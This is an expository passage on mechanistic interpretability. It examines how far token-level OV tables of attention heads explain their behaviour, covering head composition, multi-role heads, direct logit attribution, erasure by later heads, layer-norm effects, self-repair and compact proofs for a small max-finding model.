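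In the table for head 2, this contribution appears under the wrong token or not at all. Suppose the "princess" model had a fifth layer with a head that attended to " lost". The vector there would contain a female component from " princess". The head might promote " her" on this sentence, but its " lost" column would not explain why. A researcher who saw only the head's attention and output could conclude that it links " lost" with " her".

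The number of such routes grows quickly with depth. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and 380,160 triples. For L10H7 alone, 120 earlier heads can write to the positions it reads. Most of these links are probably weak. Elhage and colleagues measure a link's strength by dividing the Frobenius norm of $W^{(2)}_{OV}W^{(1)}_{OV}$ by the norms of the two matrices, which shows whether the later head reads from the directions that the earlier one writes to. In their two-layer model, such chains reduced the error only slightly, though a model with two layers has room for few of them.

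*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that information from neighbouring tokens is widespread even early in a network. In layer 1 of its model, five of the six heads are at least weakly involved in attending to the previous token. When a later head attends to a token, the vector it reads may therefore also contain information from several heads about the token before it. A large $c_j$ matters only if the later head reads the directions $c_j$ occupies. For L10H7, the table matched real text fairly well even though ten layers precede the head, so its values must depend mostly on the source token.

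### Words split into several tokens

Words that the tokenizer splits are a common case in which the attended token alone is not enough to predict what a head promotes or suppresses. For example, "Berkeley" without a leading space becomes "Ber" and "keley", and L10H7 suppresses " Berkeley" when it attends to "keley".

This could happen in two ways. The fragment "keley" rarely occurs in any other word, so the weights could link it directly to " Berkeley", and the "keley" column would show the link. Alternatively, an earlier head could move "Ber" to the next position, where L10H7 could read the complete name, and the table would miss the link. The example comes from running text, so it fits both explanations, but comparing the "keley" column with the head's output on the full text would distinguish them.

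For a fragment that occurs in hundreds of words, only the second route can work. The column for "an" or "er" is the same for every word that contains the fragment, so information about the rest of the word has to come from neighbouring positions. Tests such as MAPS use only single-token words, which avoids this problem but provides no evidence about names and technical terms that span several tokens.

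### Columns that the head never uses

The copy score and the eigenvalue score weight every column equally, although a head may attend to only a small part of the vocabulary. A head that attends almost only to names also has columns for verbs, brackets and fragments of code, but these describe inputs the head rarely receives.

Training has little influence on these columns. Let $L$ be the prediction error and $g_i$ its gradient with respect to the head's output at position $i$. With the attention weights fixed, the gradient for the OV matrix is

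$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{OV}} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, g_i\, x_j^{\top}$$

If a token's attention weight is always close to zero, its vector $x_j$ contributes almost nothing to the sum. The token's column in the table is then largely a by-product of the columns the head does use, because all columns are mixtures of the same 64 patterns. A surprising entry in that column may have no function.

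This can badly distort a score. A head that copies 500 names and no other token has a copy score of 1% in GPT-2 small, even if names receive 90% of its attention in real text. One remedy is to weight each token by use:

$$\frac{\sum_a w_a\, c_a}{\sum_a w_a}$$

where $c_a$ is 1 if token $a$ counts as copied and 0 otherwise, and $w_a$ is the total attention that the head gives to $a$ in a large sample of text. For the head in the example, this score is 90%. Weighting by frequency alone would not be enough, because a head can ignore very common words. The attention weights should also be multiplied by the length of the value vector, or the start token will dominate in heads that rest there.

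### Weighting directions by how much the data vary

The same problem affects directions in the residual stream. A head can respond strongly to a direction along which real vectors hardly differ, but this response has little effect on how its output varies. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* corrects for this when comparing heads by replacing $W_{OV}$ with $W_{OV} Z S$. The columns of $Z$ are the perpendicular directions along which real residual-stream vectors vary around their mean, and the diagonal of $S$ gives the amount of variation along each.

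For example, a head might multiply one direction by 1 and another by 10. If real vectors vary by about 5 along the first and by 0.01 along the second, the weighted values are 5 and 0.1. The first direction is then fifty times as important, even though the weights alone make the second seem ten times as important.

If $W$ is the weighted matrix, $W^{\top}W$ describes the directions a head reads, and $WW^{\top}$ describes those it writes. The similarity between two heads in what they read or write is the cosine similarity of the corresponding matrices, flattened into vectors. Unrelated heads also overlap somewhat. Without data weighting, two random heads of this model's size have an expected similarity of about 0.14. The baseline for the weighted version comes from simulated random heads.

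Among the layer-1 heads that attend to the previous token, the similarity of what they read was at or slightly below the random baseline, and the similarity of what they write was at or slightly above it. The paper describes these effects as weak, and they don't show that training made the heads less similar.

The researchers can also sample only tokens that a particular attention behaviour selects, which brings the QK circuit into the comparison. They don't use the method to correct a table of tokens, but $W_U W_{OV} Z S$ would be a natural counterpart to such a table, with one column for each direction of variation. Variation is only a rough guide to importance, because the input varies little over a whole dataset along a direction that matters for one rare word. Subtracting the mean also removes any constant part of the input, even though that part can still have a constant effect on the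 logits.

### Several behaviours in one head

A single label for a head assumes that it does one thing. L1H1, the strongest previous-token head in the same four-layer model, gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. To find out what else it does, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each reading one direction and writing one direction. Training favours a split in which the model needs only a few pieces on any given token, and requires that removing any combination of the others leave the output nearly unchanged.

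One query piece matters on 96.7% of tokens. It works with a key piece that matters on 99.8% of tokens to direct attention to recent tokens. Removing this query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended there, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect.

The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which matters on 16% of tokens, mainly brackets, punctuation, newlines and common words such as "the" and "and". This pair directs attention to syntax boundaries. L1H4 can attend to a boundary many tokens back, whereas L1H1 mainly attends more to the current token when that token is a boundary. Information about the last boundary could help a model close a bracket or continue a list.

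A third behaviour connects verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" or "there". It is strongest in L1H3 and weaker in L1H5, and the attention sometimes goes to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The behaviour uses two key pieces, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". They tend to act alongside the same value pieces, but at least one value piece acts only with the "there" piece.

These behaviours share a head's OV matrix, which receives no information about why the head attended to a token. For equal attention, two behaviours can produce different outputs only if they attend to source vectors with different contents. A head's functions should therefore appear in the table as groups of columns, such as one for punctuation and one for nouns. Averaging over all columns mixes these groups, while scoring each group separately would show whether a head copies nouns but does something else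 with brackets.

### How many heads have a single role?

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at every head in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool that Gould and colleagues used on successor heads, on the outputs of all the heads in a layer together. Each learned feature is a direction $d_i$ that divides into one segment per head, and the share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

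$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

For each of the 144 heads, they read the text examples that most strongly activated the ten features with the highest shares. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly had syntactic features, such as those for single tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens. In layers 4 to 9, the features covered more complex grammatical and semantic patterns, which a table indexed by single tokens describes less well.

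Kissane and colleagues found some features in attention layers that don't depend on one particular source word. One is active inside questions and promotes "?", and others respond to the general topic, such as pets. They also found that some induction heads act mainly when a long stretch of text has repeated, while others need only a short match. Two induction heads that differ in this way could have identical OV tables.

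The 90% estimate depends on human judgement about which features are related. The features also don't capture everything, and in a sample of 30 per layer, people could interpret about 80% on average. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that the combined output of a layer's heads has a low-rank structure, which it presents as a challenge for methods of this kind. Ten features are also a small sample, and a head that seems to have one role may have others further down the list.

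The count also doesn't show how much each role matters. A head can have five unrelated roles while one of them accounts for most of its effect. L10H7 is the best-documented head with one dominant role, copy suppression, but the share of its effect that copy suppression explains depends heavily on the measure. A label is more useful when it comes with that share and the kind of text on which researchers measured it.

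### Copying that no single unit performs

Several heads can also share one function. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained replacements for the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. Each replacement layer has thousands of small units that attend like heads but read one direction and write one direction. Only a few dozen to about a hundred of them are active at each token. In Pythia-160M, one unit performs induction only for the word "you", and it corresponds almost equally to two original heads, L5H0 and L5H7. About 25% of the learned units are spread across several original heads.

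For example, in Llama-3.1-8B on the prompt "36+62=", three units move information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

The three units together transmit the exact number, but no single unit can copy numbers in general. Each unit writes in only one direction, so every column of its table is a multiple of the same list of logit changes. At most $2k$ tokens can therefore rank among the top $k$ of their own columns, $k$ for positive multiples and $k$ for negative ones. With $k = 5$, that is ten of the more than 100,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary, so a copy score computed for each unit separately would be close to zero.

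## What the table assumes about the path from head to output

Even if a head reads exactly the vector that its column in $M$ starts from, the column gives the correct logit changes only if the head's output reaches the logits unchanged. The product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ applies the unembedding directly after the head, so it leaves out every later layer and the final layer normalisation. Testing the table by removing the head also assumes that the rest of the network behaves as before. Each of these assumptions fails for some heads, and researchers have measured the size of the failure in several cases.

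### Direct and indirect effects

The table $M$ describes only a head's direct effect. It leaves out indirect effects, which arise when later heads and MLPs process what the head wrote.

Researchers measure the direct effect on real text with direct logit attribution. They take the vector that the head wrote, divide it by the scale that the final layer normalisation applied at that position, and take the dot product with a token's row of $W_U$. Because the head's output is a sum over source tokens, the attribution splits in the same way. If $u_b$ is the row for output token $b$ and $\sigma_i$ is the scale at destination $i$, source $j$ contributes

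$$\frac{A_{ij}\; u_b^{\top} W_{OV}\, x_j}{\sigma_i}$$

to the logit of $b$. If $x_j$ were the bare embedding of token $a$ and $\sigma_i$ were 1, this would equal $A_{ij} M_{ba}$, which is what the table predicts. Comparing the two therefore tests the table, and this is how McDougall and colleagues checked the table of L10H7 against OpenWebText.

To measure how much of L10H7's effect takes the direct path, they also replaced the head's output with its average value on some routes through the network and left it unchanged on others. Most of the head's effect on the prediction error was direct. Up to half of the indirect effect ran through the other suppressing head, L11H10. Once L10H7 has lowered the logit of "love", L11H10 attends to "love" less. Cutting only the link between the two heads makes L11H10 suppress the word as if L10H7 had not already lowered its logit, so the model suppresses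 it too much.

Heads in earlier layers have much smaller direct effects. According to a footnote by McDougall and colleagues, removing a head's direct effect raises the average error by less than 0.05 for every head in layers 0 to 8 except L8H10. For ten of the twelve heads in layer 10, including L10H7, the increase exceeds 0.05. The threshold is doubtful, because the paper's chart for L10H7 shows an increase of only about 0.01. The contrast between early and late layers is probably more reliable than the numbers.

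An early head's table can therefore be accurate and still show little of what the head does, as with L5H5 in the sentences about Mary and John.

Averages over all text can also hide large effects on a few tokens. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that a head's significant direct effects are sparse, so they studied each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Gains and losses can also cancel in an average. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 of GPT-2 small have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions.

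### Later components that erase a head's output

Each component only adds to the residual stream, but a later one can cancel an earlier vector by adding its negative. Suppose a head writes $(2, 0)$, which raises the logit of "bottom" by 2. A later head attends to the same position with a weight of 0.5, and its OV matrix multiplies the first coordinate by −1.8. It writes $(-1.8, 0)$, so only 0.2 of the original 2 reaches the logits, although the first head's table still shows 2.

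Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a trained head whose output disappears in this way. Their model, GELU-4L, has four layers of eight heads and separate embedding and unembedding matrices. To track how much of a head's output $b$ remains in the residual stream $a$, they used the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

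which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing remains along its direction. On 300 random samples of training text, the ratio for L0H2 rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there through layer 1. After the attention heads of layer 2 it was 0.12.

Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, and together they remove 90.7% of it in the median case. To test whether these heads respond to L0H2 or would write that vector regardless, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input to the heads' value vectors. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the heads reading what L0H2 wrote.

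Direct logit attribution counts the effects of L0H2 and the erasing heads separately, even though they largely cancel. Janiak and colleagues measured contributions to the logit gap between the model's two most likely next tokens. L0H2's contribution and the erasing heads' response to it had a correlation of −0.70. The fitted slope was −0.61, so the erasing heads on average cancelled about 61% of what L0H2 seemed to add.

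To exploit the error, they found four tokens whose unembedding rows line up with L0H2's output ("bottom", "State", "Church" and a double underscore) and wrote a prompt for each that makes the model predict it. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the logit for " bottom" is 1.07 higher than the logit for " top", and attribution credits L0H2 with promoting " bottom". Replacing L0H2's input with unrelated text 300 times left this credit almost unchanged. For the four other heads with the highest attributions, the same replacement changed their credit greatly.

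The replacement shows only that L0H2's apparent contribution doesn't depend on the prompt. The projection ratios show that the contribution disappears before the logits. A constant output like this would also be visible in $M$, where the same tokens would top every column. If the output varied with the attended token, its erasure would be much harder to spot, because the early head's table would look like an ordinary copying head's.

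Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model. They recommend testing attributions on prompts with different correct answers and comparing them with the results of activation patching, which replaces a component's activations with those from another input and recomputes the later layers.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much of a vector's direction is preserved, depending on the layer where it is written. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, a vector written before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction when it reaches the unembedding. A vector written in the last third of the network keeps up to eight tenths, although preservation falls again in the final layer.

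Cancellation is also common across the whole network. Oskin splits a token's logit into signed contributions from individual MLP neurons and individual dimensions of attention heads. Across eighteen models, the median is about eight units of contribution towards the predicted token and seven against it for every unit of net support. One positive entry in one head's table is therefore a weak guide to the token's final logit. Oskin attributes the opposing contributions mostly to maintaining the residual stream, not to a rival prediction, but this is a recent single-author preprint and the interpretation needs independent checks.

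### Reading mid-network vectors through the unembedding

Training fits $W_U$ to the residual stream as it stands after the last layer. Researchers call it the logit lens when they apply $W_U$ earlier than that:

$$p^{(l)} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(W_U\, x^{(l)}\right)$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the stream at layer $l$, usually after the final layer normalisation. On the whole stream, the lens gives a provisional prediction. On one head's output, it gives the tokens that the head promotes, and the full OV circuit does the same for a head that reads a bare embedding.

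The lens works only if vectors inside the network share a basis with the output vocabulary, so that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this as the main limit in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods. They consider the condition often true of the residual stream, because layers add to it. They expect the lens to be less accurate for components inside attention and MLP blocks, and in models whose representations rotate from layer to layer. They describe the method as needing little compute and its evidence as correlational.

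A head's output is in the residual stream once $W_O$ has expanded it, but an early head may write in a direction that only the next few layers use. Its dot products with the rows of $W_U$ are then close to accidental, and some tokens will still rank highest. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes a symptom of this in the logit lens, where rare tokens dominate the top predictions in early layers, most likely because there are tens of thousands of them and only a thousand very common ones. If obscure tokens rank highest in an early head's columns, the cause may be the same.

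Oskin's measurements show how much the choice of basis matters. He tested whether what one component writes in the middle of the network matches what a later component reads. Scoring the writer through the unembedding and the reader through its own layer's basis gave a correlation of −0.02, no better than chance. He built the layer's basis by placing each candidate token at a fixed position in many held-out texts and averaging the vectors that reach the layer. Scoring both components in that basis gave a correlation of 0.28 and beat a random control in 76% of cases, revealing a connection that scoring the writer through the unembedding had missed.

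The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues tries to correct the mismatch. It learns a matrix $B_l$ and an offset $b_l$ for each layer and computes

$$\text{logits}^{(l)} = W_U\left(B_l\, x^{(l)} + b_l\right)$$

$B_l$ and $b_l$ are trained to minimise the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities and the model's final ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this makes the lens better at showing what the model is likely to predict than what it is computing. The learned step can skip intermediate results and give something close to the final answer.

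Inserting $B_l$ into the table, as $W_U B_l W_{OV} W_E$, would make it harder to interpret, because $B_l$ learns whatever correlates with the final prediction. If a direction usually appears in the stream when later layers are about to predict "Mary", the tuned table can show a head that writes this direction as promoting "Mary", even though those later layers do the promoting. The table would also depend on text and extra training, not only on the model's weights.

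### What layer normalisation changes

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that every step of layer normalisation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, apart from the division. The divisor changes from one position to the next, so no fixed weight can replace it.

The final normalisation divides the whole vector by a positive number, and the head's own input normalisation multiplies a whole column of $M$ by a positive number. Neither can flip the sign of a centred entry or change the order of tokens within a column, so copy scores stay the same, provided that the learned scales are already part of the weights. The sizes of the entries do change, and columns for different source tokens can shrink by different amounts, so the eigenvalue score and comparisons between columns are less reliable.

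A bigger problem appears when one asks how much the logit would change without the head. Removing a head's output also changes the divisor, which rescales everything that the other components wrote. Let $\ell$ be the token's centred logit, $d$ the head's direct logit attribution, and $S$ and $S'$ the divisors with and without the head. The head's actual direct effect on the logit is

$$\left(1 - \frac{S}{S'}\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\, d$$

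Suppose $\ell$ is 15, $d$ is 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the divisor by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The actual effect is $-0.30 + 0.51 = 0.21$, less than half of the attributed 0.5.

Baroni and colleagues compared attribution with the actual direct effect for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For the logit of the correct next token, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. This figure doesn't apply to every column, because the rescaling multiplies all logits by the same factor and so affects the gap between two plausible tokens less than the logits themselves. If the gap between "Mary" and "John" in the example were 3.5 and the head's attributed share 0.5, the actual effect on the gap would be $-0.07 + 0.51 = 0.44$.

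Baroni and colleagues also replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and retrained the model briefly after each replacement. For GPT-2 small this took 300 training steps. The new model's error on OpenWebText was 0.07 higher than that of a copy that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation. In the new model, the discrepancy between attribution and direct effect was zero. Such models are useful for checking a table, though Baroni and colleagues caution that the new models' internals are similar but not identical to those of the originals.

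### Removing a head and measuring the loss

A natural way to test a table is to remove the head and see whether the tokens it promotes lose ground. Often they lose less than the table predicts, because other parts of the network make up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair and define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta d$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit when they swap the head's output for its output on unrelated text, and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's own attribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the network has repaired $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

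When an attention head is removed, later components can compensate for its lost contribution, which is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" tested each head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens and found self-repair for many of them. It also appeared in other model families, especially in later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

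Repair occurred even in the last layer of Pythia models, where the heads and the MLP work in parallel, so only the final layer normalisation can respond to a head's removal. If the removed output pointed the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it shrinks the normalisation's divisor and enlarges the other contributions. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank in about 91% of cases on the tokens the head affected most. Rushing and Nanda count this rescaling as self-repair, whereas Baroni and colleagues include the same rescaling in the direct effect. On average, it compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect, which Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough estimate.

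Some of the repair comes from MLP neurons that normally erase part of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to the repair offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

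#### Backup heads and suppressing heads

Researchers first noticed self-repair in the sentences about Mary and John, when they removed the name movers. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after they removed the name movers. If a head's contribution went from $x_c$ to $y_c$, its share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

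with the sum over all components after the name movers. The suppressing heads L10H7 and L11H10 account for 39%. Without the name movers, earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so these heads attend to "Mary" less and subtract less from its logit. A head that goes from −1.5 to −0.3 has contributed 1.2 to the repair without promoting anything.

Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which copy names and contribute little while the name movers work. McDougall and colleagues combined the weights of a name mover with those of later heads and found that copying a name makes backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers removes this effect, so the backup heads copy the name themselves.

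The backup heads' tables don't show that these heads are usually idle on this task. The signal that restrains them is also hard to see in the name movers' tables. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of that signal that points along the correct name's unembedding vector, most backup heads behaved much as before. The part that controls them must therefore lie largely perpendicular to that vector, so it doesn't affect the diagonal entries that copy scores use.

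The heads called "backup" may act as backups only on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also move names on more general text. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads started to move names there too. This suggests that several heads respond when a name needs to be moved, and that the earliest one usually moves it. Previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be subject to self-repair, although Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal.

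Because of self-repair, removing a head can cause only a small loss even when the table is right, and the table can't be used to predict the size of the loss. Rushing and Nanda consider it unclear what the "true effect" of a perfectly repaired head would be. They advise against replacing outputs with zeros, which disturbs the divisor most, and recommend freezing layer normalisation or testing single paths instead of whole heads. Removing anything also puts the network into states that ordinary text might never produce, so some apparent repair may be caused by the experiment itself.

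### A model in which the reading supports a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* studies a model that avoids nearly all of these difficulties. It has one layer with one head, no MLP and no layer normalisation. The input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the model has to output the largest. The head's output goes directly to the unembedding, so no later component can erase it or make up for the head's absence.

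The researchers trained 151 such models from different random starts, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy. In the weights, the head's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the attended number, whatever the last number in the list is, so a number gets about $e^{1.24} \approx 3.4$ times the attention of the number just below it. The OV table then copies the attended number, raising its logit above all others if the number is greater than about 7. The exceptions matter only when all four numbers are very small, which happens in around 0.01% of lists.

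The list 50, 49, 49, 49 shows how the two parts work together. The head gives 50 a weight of $3.4/(3.4+3) \approx 0.53$ and the three 49s a combined weight of 0.47. If it copies both numbers equally well, it promotes 50 slightly more than 49. If 50 got less than 3 times the weight of each 49, the head would promote 49 more.

A description of the weights like this one is normally supported by examples and averages. Here the researchers used it to prove lower bounds on the model's accuracy, with a computer doing the calculations for each trained model.

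| Method of proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million lists | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the separate QK, OV and direct-path tables | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also assume the worst about groups of small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method works because, in this architecture, a model that is right on certain simplified lists with at most three different numbers must also be right on every list that reduces to them. Checking the simplified lists takes about four million times less arithmetic than running the model on every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points below the model's actual accuracy. The weight-based reading is therefore accurate enough here to guarantee most of the model's performance on all inputs.

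The shorter proofs are weaker because they replace whatever the interpretation doesn't cover with its worst possible value. The closer the attention table was to the simple pattern described above, the tighter the bounds that relied on that pattern. The researchers could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about the OV table. They still had to multiply the matrix out, even though they knew it copies.

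Small errors were a further obstacle. The attention table is almost exactly a single pattern plus a little noise that hardly affects the model. But when the researchers simplified each of the matrices that make up the table separately and assumed the worst about how the leftover errors combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee on accuracy was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up across the layers of a larger network.
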